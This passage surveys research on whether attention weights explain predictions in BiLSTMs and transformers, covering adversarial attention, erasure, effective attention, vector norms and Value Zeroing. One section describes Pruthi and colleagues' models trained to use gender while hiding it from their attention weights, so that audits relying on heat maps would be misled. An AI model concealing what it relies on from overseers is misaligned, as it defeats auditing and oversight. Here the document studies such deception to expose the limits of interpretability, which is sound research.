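People who read attention weights as an explanation usually assume that the output depends most on the words with the largest weights. Researchers can test this by changing the words or the weights and checking whether the output changes. Several groups did so in 2019, mostly on recurrent networks that classified texts. They disagreed about what the results meant and what an explanation has to rule out.

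### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and compute a hidden state for each word. One attention layer combined these states into a single vector, which a final layer used to make the prediction. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, identifying diabetes from hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news stories. Each prediction had one set of attention weights over the words, which is much simpler than attention in a transformer, with its many heads and layers.

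Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures. The gradient estimates how much the output would change if the word changed slightly while its attention weight stayed the same. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They then compared the word rankings from attention with those from each measure using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

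| Texts | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Notes on patients with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles that combine two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

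The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately, so no information passes between words before the attention layer. Its attention weights agreed with the gradients much better than the BiLSTM's did. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states caused the weaker agreement, because each state can contain information from the whole text, while a heat map assigns that state's weight to a single word.

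The low correlations might also be partly noise, since a long text has many irrelevant words whose order in any ranking means little. But noise should also have weakened the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher than attention's correlation with either by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention might still give the most weight to the same few words that the other measures rank highest.

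They also argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction. To test this, they kept a trained model's hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had originally received a large weight. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a large weight, and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

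They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. If $\hat\alpha$ is the original set of weights and $\tilde\alpha$ the alternative, the search was

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The full search looked for several alternatives at once and also pushed them apart. For many texts, it found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. In the review above, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the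 prediction stayed at 0.01.

Notes on patients with diabetes were a consistent exception. Changing the attention weights for these notes changed the prediction, probably because a few words in such a note are almost decisive by themselves.

The limit on how much the output may change is more lenient than it looks when a model is confident. A prediction of 0.01 may rise to 0.02 or fall to 0, so alternative weights that made the model even more certain would count as leaving its prediction unchanged.

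### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting "waste" would be misleading, because "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. This conclusion assumes that if a set of weights explains a prediction, no very different set should produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call this premise exclusivity in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

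The premise is easy to doubt. Suppose someone took the bus to work and could have arrived just as early by bicycle. The bus explains how they got there but not why they were on time, since they would have been on time anyway. Similarly, a set of weights could describe how a model computed its output even if the output did not depend on those particular weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. They conceded that exclusivity is a reasonable demand for anyone who wants to understand the whole relationship between a model's inputs and outputs. Jain and Wallace had noticed that their search might be uncovering other, equally good explanations, but thought a model should then highlight all of them.

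Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights, because it treated the weights as numbers that could be set freely. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that layer and searched for new weights separately for each text. No model generated these alternative weights, so users would never see them in a heat map. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single output, and it is unsurprising that a solution exists. Nobody had shown that one model, with one set of parameters, could produce such misleading weights for all its texts.

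Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of BiLSTM and six of the same datasets. The simplest is to give every word the same weight, retrain the model, and see whether it gets worse. If it doesn't, attention was unnecessary and its weights are a poor test case for either side. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. On the two news datasets, uniform weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so they dropped both. The drop was also small on SST, a set of short film review sentences, but they kept it as a borderline case.

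They next measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot between models for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

Another test is whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network cannot move information between words, so the weights help it only if they favor words that are informative on their own. The table gives the network's F1 under different weights.

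| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights guided the simple network better than the weights that network learned itself, which would be hard to explain if the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary.

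The last row comes from their fourth test, a fairer version of the adversarial search. They trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible:

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here $b$ is the original model, $a$ is the adversary, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the adversary for attention that differs from the original model's. The adversary now has to use the same parameters for every text.

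Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models matched the original models' F1 to within 0.01 on all four datasets, even though their attention weights diverged from the originals' by an average of 0.41 to 0.51. This confirmed part of what Jain and Wallace had claimed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that the text-by-text search exaggerates the effect, because it reaches much larger changes in attention than any single trained model did for the same change in predictions. On the diabetes data, raising the average divergence to 0.65 lowered the adversary's F1 from 0.775 to 0.690.

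Adversarial weights usually worked poorly in the simple network, and on SST and IMDB they did worse than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own predictions depend on those words. On IMDB, the simple network had an F1 of only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, while the adversary itself scored 0.905. The adversary predicted well even though its attention fell on unhelpful words, presumably because the hidden states at those words contained useful information from elsewhere in the review. An ordinary BiLSTM can move information in the same way.

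### Erasing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention identifies the important hidden states among those the attention layer receives. This is a lower standard than identifying the important words in the text. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted ratings from reviews, with five or ten possible answers. Some applied attention to all the words, and others had a final attention layer over sentences.

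Serrano and Smith erased an item by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 again. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training. They compared erasing the item with the largest weight to erasing a random one.

Erasing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random item, and most exceptions occurred when the two items' weights were almost equal. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither erasure changed the model's answer in 84% to 90% of texts, although most of these texts had only a handful of sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread out. For example, a question about sport may mention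 sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough.

Erasing one item at a time cannot account for that kind of redundancy, so they also erased items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the model's answer changed. A good ranking should need few erasures to change the answer. They compared the ranking by attention with a random order, a ranking by gradient (how strongly the model's decision responds to each weight), and a ranking by the product of gradient and weight.

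Ranking items by attention usually worked better than the random order but often much worse than ranking them by gradients. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoder mixed information between items, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention to change the answer on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. When the models applied recurrent encoders to whole texts, changing the answer often required erasing a large share of the words. Many of these words had weights so small that a heat map would barely show them.

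Models whose encoders mixed each word only with its near neighbours needed far fewer erasures, and models with no encoder needed fewer still. In these last models, attention was about as good a guide as the gradients, or better. This matches the result for Jain and Wallace's averaging model, although the two papers tested attention in different ways. In both, the main obstacle seems to be that the encoder mixes the words together before they reach the attention layer.

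Serrano and Smith could show only that attention often misses a smaller set of items that changes the answer, which another quick method finds. Finding the smallest such set would mean trying every combination, which is impractical for long texts, so they did not claim that gradients give the correct ranking.

### Models trained to hide their attention

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) examined whether a model can be trained to use information such as gender while giving it almost no attention. If so, a company that has to show that its hiring model ignores gender could offer the model's attention weights as evidence even though the model uses gender.

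They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other. The sum is the total attention on forbidden words, and the penalty grows without limit as that total approaches 1. Each task was one in which a model needs the forbidden words to do as well as it does. In one, the correct answer was simply the gender of the pronouns in a biography. In another, Pruthi and colleagues attached a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and forbade the review itself.

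The table gives results for the strongest penalty. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Model | Attention on forbidden words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from pronouns | Word vectors only | 99.2 → 0.8 | 100 → 99.2 | 66.8 |
| Gender from pronouns | BiLSTM | 96.8 → below 0.000001 | 100 → 100 | 63.3 |
| Surgeon or other physician | BiLSTM | 50.3 → below 0.01 | 96.4 → 96.7 | 93.3 |
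| Sentiment of review | BiLSTM | 77.7 → 0.07 | 76.9 → 61.0 | 49.1 |
| Sentiment of review | BERT, head with most attention | 96.2 → below 0.001 | 90.8 → 90.2 | 50.4 |

The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on film reviews, where nearly half of the text was forbidden. In the other cases, hiding the attention reduced accuracy little or not at all. The problem is not limited to recurrent networks, because it also occurred in BERT, which is a transformer. Pruthi and colleagues had even blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words inside BERT, which prevented permitted words from picking up the forbidden information.

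To find out how the simpler models managed this, they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training. The BiLSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because its recurrent connections had already copied the information to neighbouring words. The model that used only word vectors fell to about 50%, so it had still relied on the pronouns' own vectors. Training had made those vectors much longer, so a tiny attention weight on them had the same effect as a large weight on a vector of ordinary length.

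Three graduate students unfamiliar with the research then judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the hidden attention, although the model with hidden attention was about as accurate and still used gender. Asked whether the highlighted words had driven the predictions, they rated the hidden version 2.67 out of 4 and the ordinary version 3.00. They gave Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial attention only 1.00, because it usually put all its weight on one uninformative word. The sample is tiny, but the results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's concern that explanations can be plausible without being faithful.

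Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the text-by-text search doesn't apply to these models, because they actually produce the misleading weights. They show that a low attention weight cannot prove that a model ignores a word unless we also know how the model was trained. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested translation, the task from which Felhi and colleagues took the idea that attention aligns one set of items with another. In English-to-German translation, a mild penalty reduced attention to the aligned source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while BLEU, a measure of translation quality, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced attention to 1.1% and BLEU to 20.6. Attention that looks like an alignment may therefore help the model translate without being essential.

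### Later language models

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe a general move since 2019 from looking at attention maps to disabling attention heads and measuring the damage. They still find maps useful for suggesting hypotheses. Some recent experiments compare attention weights with the effects of interventions in newer models, but the results are less conclusive than their summaries suggest.

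In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help models that predict the next word keep track of earlier text. In every head and layer of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of Llama 3.2, they added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of each of these tokens before the softmax.

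With $\delta=2$, the average weight on the chosen tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama (24%). The share of all attention that moved was much smaller than these relative increases. The increases are also modest for such a large $\delta$, since adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only for tokens five positions back, but most of the distances they later tested were longer.

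Dangal and Shakya report no significant improvement in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama. OPT improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones. The larger Llama got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from two random seeds. It is also unclear whether the points measure attention or prediction quality. Dangal and Shakya define "degradation" by a formula for how attention declines with distance, but elsewhere use the word for worse predictions, and their description of this experiment doesn't specify which they mean. If the points refer to attention, the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour.

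A separate experiment measured behaviour more clearly by having the models read four sentences about people with invented names, then testing whether they ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Dangal and Shakya claim that the decline in attention failed to predict success, citing the contrast between OPT and the smaller Llama. But their figures for those two models show the opposite pattern. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT had lost less of its attention than Llama (82% against 90%) and was correct more often (84% against 58.5%).

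The results within each model support the claim better. OPT's score rose from 36% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84% at 80, and Llama's rose from 35.5% to 58.5%, while attention declined over the same range. Increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Average attention at a given distance is therefore a poor guide to what a model can retrieve from that distance, but this experiment does not rule out that particular heads with large weights retrieved the facts.

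Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied attention over layers instead of words. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. Javadov tested a design in which each step inside a layer takes a weighted average of earlier states, with the weights computed by a softmax. The weights show how much each step takes from the original word vectors, older blocks of layers, the latest completed block and the block in progress.

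He removed one of these sources at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered 200 artificial questions about which value was paired with a given key. The weights in the table are averages over layers at the last token of the answer, for questions the model got right. "Attention step" and "feed-forward step" are the two parts of each layer.

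| Source | Weight, attention step | Cost of removal | Weight, feed-forward step | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Block in progress | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight was never the one whose removal did the most harm. In the feed-forward step, the word vectors had less than half the weight of the block in progress, but removing them had about five times the effect. Javadov concludes that average weights are a misleading indicator of causal importance.

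The sizes of the weights are misleading, but their order is mostly right. In both steps, ranking the sources by weight gives the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing each one, except that the top two are swapped. Averaging the weights over all the layers may also explain some of the mismatch, because it can hide a source that matters in only a few of them. Felhi's encoder score has the same weakness. Almost the entire effect of removing the word vectors, for example, came from the first third of the layers.

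Javadov also loaded an ordinary transformer into the same software, which gave it weights over layers by a fixed formula. These weights did not depend on the input, but a heat map alone would not reveal this because they looked like any others, with 0.84 on the block in progress.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) gives a smaller example. Konda trained a two-layer transformer to tell whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1 (roughly, whether it has finitely or infinitely many rational points) from the first 128 terms of a number sequence associated with the curve. Konda then patched the hidden state at one position at a time, replacing it with the one from a curve of the other rank. Patching the 31st term had the largest effect, yet that term received less than 1% of the attention in the head whose weights Konda lists. The 11th term received 10% of that head's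 attention, but patching it had one of the smaller effects.

This does not prove that the model read the 31st term without attention, because another head may have attended to it. Attention weights also indicated the right kind of input, though not the particular inputs that mattered most. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave more attention to prime-numbered positions than to the others, and the terms at prime positions determine all the rest.

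### From predictions to latent variables

Most of these experiments measure what happens to a prediction, whereas Felhi's encoder score supports a claim about which words supplied the information in a variable such as $z_1$. If removing $z_1$'s attention to "woman" left the regenerated sentence unchanged, that claim could still be true, because the decoder might have taken the subject from another variable.

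A better test would measure the change in $z_1$ itself. The researcher could replace one word at a time and record how far the mean of the variable's bell curve moves:

$$D_i=\lVert \mu_1(w)-\mu_1(w^{(i)})\rVert$$

Here $\mu_1(w)$ is the mean of $z_1$ for the sentence $w$, and $w^{(i)}$ is the same sentence with word $i$ replaced. Comparing the words' ranking by $D_i$ with their ranking by attention would repeat Jain and Wallace's correlation test with the variable in place of the prediction. The distance should be judged against the spread of the bell curve, since random sampling would hide a shift much smaller than that spread. Replacing words is safer than deleting them, because a sentence without its subject is unlike the training data.

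Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform weights would also be a useful control in Felhi's model. Each attention head would then give every variable the same mixture of words, so the variables could specialise only through later processing. If the variables still separated subjects from verbs, the learned weights would explain less of the separation.

The 2019 findings about encoders apply more directly to Felhi's model, because they concern what happens before the attention layer. Attention was a much better guide to what drove the output when each attended vector came from a single word. Felhi's encoder mixes the words before the latent variables attend to them, so his model is more like the BiLSTMs than the averaging model. Its training does not penalise attention to the subject, but information can still reach a variable through a neighbouring word, or through a small weight on a long value vector.

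Variable 10 in Felhi's 16-variable model would be a good place to look for this, because it has the most control over the subject although its attention almost never peaks on the subject. If replacing "woman" with "man" moved variable 10 about as far as variable 0, relative to each variable's spread, information about the subject would be reaching variable 10 by a route that the largest attention weights do not show.

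## Whether attending to a word means encoding it

A latent variable can attend to "woman" without encoding the subject, for example when the value vector for that word is close to zero or mostly describes the neighbouring words. People who use attention weights to infer what a variable encodes assume that such cases are rare. The best reason to think so is that some attention heads follow grammar very closely, although nobody trained them to.

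### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 attention heads of the smaller of the two original BERT models. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training, taking the other word that a given word attends to most as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of newspaper sentences. Their baseline always chose the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word to the right, using the best distance for each grammatical relation.

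| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner attends to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object attends to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessor attends to the thing possessed | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition attends to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject attends to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

BERT was trained to fill in missing words and predict whether one passage followed another, without grammatical labels. Choosing the best of 144 heads inflates the score slightly, but not enough to explain a lead of more than 40 points. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing correctly 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a system with hand-written rules.

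The evidence is much weaker for the subject relation, which is the one that matters for $z_1$. The best head beats the baseline by only 13 points. In that head the subject attends to the verb, so the head carries information about the verb to the subject's position.

Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads together, along with ordinary word vectors. It attached 77% of words to the right place in the syntax tree, far more than any single head. Syntax is therefore decodable from BERT's attention weights. But the hidden states that those weights help to produce might contain something else, because a head that attends to the right word may copy only some of the information about it.

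Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, give a more general defence of attention. They argue that if attention explained nothing, a transformer would do no better than its feed-forward layers alone, which process each position separately. Transformers do better, so attention must help determine the output wherever a task needs context. Naim and Asher concede that some classification tasks may not need context.

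This argument is sound, but it concerns attention in general. To explain one prediction by one set of weights, Naim and Asher need something like the premise that Wiegreffe and Pinter called exclusivity, which is that each output corresponds to a single set of weights. Often, more than one set of weights can produce the same output.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose three words have the one-number value vectors 0, 1 and 2. A variable receives 1 whether the attention weights are (0, 1, 0) or (0.5, 0, 0.5). A heat map would show attention to the second word in the first case and to the other two words in the second case, but no probe of the variable could distinguish the two cases.

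Brunner, Liu and colleagues showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that different sets of attention weights can produce the same outputs in real transformers when a text has more positions than each value vector has numbers. Naim and Asher put the threshold one position higher because the weights must also sum to 1. Each head in the BERT model that Clark and colleagues studied has value vectors of 64 numbers, and their passages ran to 128 tokens, so many other sets of weights could have produced the same outputs. Felhi's SNLI sentences average about nine words, so this problem probably doesn't affect his encoder score.

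*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) limits the objection further. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, so it cannot produce arbitrary weights, and the paper finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. In the example, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) are a real alternative only if some query could have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar complaint about adversarial weights that no model had computed.

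Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no influence on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1. But these numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some of them are negative, so they are hard to read as shares of attention. Naim and Asher therefore changed the projection to preserve the sum:

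$$A_{\text{eff}}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{Im}([T,\mathbf 1])}(A)$$

$A$ holds one position's attention weights, each row of $T$ is one word's value vector, and $[T,\mathbf 1]$ adds a column of ones. The projection keeps only the part of $A$ that affects either the output or the sum of the weights. The result is called efficient attention. In the example, both sets of weights become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

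Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but it can be. With the same three values, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become roughly (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Their proof handles two words and then reduces longer texts to shorter ones by leaving out a word. That step requires the remaining weights to sum to 1, and they may not.

A more serious problem is that efficient attention depends only on the output and the value vectors, so it doesn't show which weights the model used. Suppose the second word's value rises from 1 to 4 while the attention weights stay the same. With weights (0, 1, 0) the output rises by 3, and with (0.5, 0, 0.5) it doesn't change. The efficient weights would give a rise of 1, which is wrong in both cases. In this case, the original weights are the better guide to where a variable gets its information.

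Naim and Asher tested the recurrent networks and other simple classifiers used in the 2019 debate, not transformers. Replacing the attention weights with their efficient versions barely changed the predictions, which follows from the algebra. They also report that adversarial and ordinary attention have nearly the same efficient version. But the efficient versions can differ even when the predictions match, because a network's final layers can turn different attention outputs into the same prediction. By one of Naim and Asher's own distance measures, the efficient versions differed by 0.15 to 0.70, while the predictions differed by 0.009 to 0.167.

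In a third experiment, replacing the weights $A$ with $1-A$ changed the predictions. Without rescaling, the new weights for a 179-word review sum to 178 instead of 1, so the change may only show that the network reacts to inputs far outside its normal range.

### What an attended position passes on

Even a unique set of weights gives only half of the calculation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the other half. They defined the contribution of word $j$ to position $i$ as the length (norm) of the vector that it adds there, which depends on more than the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$:

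$$\text{contribution of } j \text{ to } i=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of word $j$ after the head's final matrix multiplication. A word with an attention weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much, although a heat map of attention weights would barely show the second word.

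In BERT, the lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average, which would rarely reverse a large difference in weight. But the lengths varied much more in some heads, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable one.

The weights were most misleading for the separator, a marker at the end of each passage in BERT's input. Clark and colleagues had found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. If attention were spread evenly, two separators in a 128-token text would receive only 1/64 of it.

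A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when the head's function doesn't apply to a word. Clark and colleagues suspected that the head then attends to the separator because doing so has little effect. In the head that connects direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns attended mostly to the separator. They also found that from layer 5 onward, slightly changing the attention on separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions.

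Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT can attend heavily to separators but add little from them because their vectors tend to be short when their attention weights are large. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Researchers now usually use the term "attention sinks" for positions that attract attention but add little. Attention sinks are the clearest case of attending without encoding, since a variable could give most of its attention to a separator and receive almost nothing from it.

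BERT also reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors instead of lowering their attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). A head that gave equal weight to "a" and "woman" would therefore usually take more from "woman".

Felhi's encoder score doesn't account for any of this. A version based on weighted vector lengths would be easy to compute, and a result from translation suggests it would be more accurate. Kobayashi and colleagues recovered word alignments in a German-to-English system more accurately from the weighted lengths than from the weights alone. Averaging over layers, as Felhi did, can also hide differences between them. In Kobayashi's example, when the decoder had just written "a" and was about to write "student", earlier layers attended to "ein"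 ("a") and later layers to "Schüler" ("student").

Vector lengths also have limits. Two long vectors can cancel out if they point in opposite directions, the rest of the layer can suppress what the head adds, and a vector's length doesn't indicate what information it carries.

### Information that arrives through other words

After the first layer, a transformer attends to vectors that already mix information from many words, much like the BiLSTMs' hidden states. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to trace each hidden state back to the input and found strong mixing. They could still identify the original token at a position by applying a learned linear map to its hidden state and finding the nearest word vector. So the vector at "woman" can be recognisable as that word and also contain a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence.

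To see how this could mislead someone, suppose that "is" takes half of its new vector from "woman" in the first layer and keeps half of its own, while "woman" stays as it was. A latent variable then gives 0.8 of its attention to "is", 0.1 to "woman" and 0.1 to other words. But if we multiply the shares through both steps, 0.5 of what it receives comes from "woman" (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1) and only 0.4 from "is". Attention rollout does this multiplication for whole networks. It assumes that a layer's attention output and the old vector it is added to contribute equally, which may be far from true.

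Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, measured the mixing by intervening. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vectors of one word $j$ to zero in every head of a layer, lets the rest of the layer run, and records how far the layer's output for word $i$ moves:

$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\big)$$

$\tilde x_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ is the output with $j$'s values set to zero. Zeroing only the values leaves the attention weights unchanged, whereas deleting word $j$ altogether would also change the queries and keys, and with them all the weights. Because Mohebbi and colleagues compare vectors at the end of the layer, the score includes the effects of the feed-forward network, which the earlier measures left out.

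They tested it on sentences in which one word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" makes "do" correct rather than "does". BERT chose correctly in 96% of the sentences, so it must have used these cue words somewhere. Raw attention weights identified the cue words less well than random scores did. Weighting by vector length helped considerably, and Value Zeroing identified them most clearly.

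This supports Value Zeroing as a measure of where information comes from. To connect it with what the hidden states encode, Mohebbi and colleagues trained probes at each layer to predict whether the missing word was singular or plural, and scored the probes by Voita and Titov's description length. They correlated these scores, layer by layer, with the share of each measure that fell on the cue words. They tested faithfulness separately by blanking out individual words and correlating the effect on BERT's answer with each measure, combined over all layers. The table gives rank correlations for BERT before and after further training on the task.

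| Measure | Probing, before | Probing, after | Blanking words, before | Blanking words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weights times vector lengths | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The probing score rose steadily with depth, which weakens the evidence from the probing correlations that a layer encodes number better when it draws more on the cue word. Any measure that also tends to rise with depth will correlate positively with the score, whatever the reason for the rise, and one gradient-based measure had a correlation of −1.00 because it fell with depth. With only a dozen or so layers, the difference between correlations of 0.65 and 0.52 could also easily be chance.

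The jumps between layers are more persuasive. In the further-trained BERT, the probe's compression (how many times shorter the labels' code becomes) rose sharply at layer 4, from 1.52 to 1.72, and at layer 9, from 2.03 to 2.45. Mohebbi and colleagues report higher scores for the cue words at the same two layers. We would expect this if the cue word's value vectors brought in the number information, although two layers are limited evidence.

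The results from blanking out words don't depend on a trend across layers, and they rank the measures in the same order. But even the highest correlation, for Value Zeroing, is only 0.31, which leaves most of the variation in a word's importance unexplained.

The method would be useful for studying Felhi's variables, especially combined with word replacement. Replacing "woman" with "man" changes everything that depends on the word, including the representations at other positions. Zeroing the value vector at "woman" in the cross-attention step removes only what the variable takes directly from that position. If variable 10 changed a lot in the first experiment and hardly at all in the second, its information about the subject must have come through other positions. Its attention weights would then correctly show where it attends, but not how it gets that information.

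### Balanced brackets

Despite these complications, a model that solves a task well might still have attention patterns that reflect the task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this weaker claim in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a language simple enough to prove results about. The language consists of balanced brackets of several types, nested to a limited depth, so "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model must use the type of the last unmatched opening bracket.

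The obvious solution is to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had found trained transformers that roughly did so. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task perfectly in very different ways.

Suppose that in the string "[()", the opening square bracket has the value vector $a$, the opening round bracket $b$, and the closing round bracket $-b$. If a head attends equally to all three, the vectors for the round brackets cancel and its output is $a$, apart from scale. The output encodes only the unmatched square bracket, even though the head attends just as much to the round brackets.

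Their theorem generalises this cancellation. Write $s(o,r)$ for the attention score (before the softmax) that a closing bracket $r$ gives to an opening bracket $o$, and let $c$ be the closing bracket that matches $o$. The balance condition is

$$s(o,r)-s(c,r)=s(o,r')-s(c,r')$$

for every matching pair and any two closing brackets $r$ and $r'$. In other words, the ratio between the weights on $o$ and $c$ must not depend on which bracket is attending to them. The condition leaves a model free to attend much more to one matched pair than to another.

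The proof that this is necessary inserts repeated copies of the same matched pair into a sequence that ends in a closing bracket. A matched pair should never affect what may come next. But if its two contributions did not cancel, they would add up with every copy and eventually outweigh the unmatched bracket, and the model would make mistakes. The contributions must therefore cancel exactly in any model that is right at every length.

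The theorem applies to transformers with two layers, whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. It assumes that the model reaches the lowest possible loss at every length and that every bracket contributes something after normalisation. Wen and colleagues also show that balance is sufficient if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent at each depth and a large enough feed-forward network follows the attention. Perfectly uniform attention meets the balance condition. When they fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, it was more than 99% accurate.

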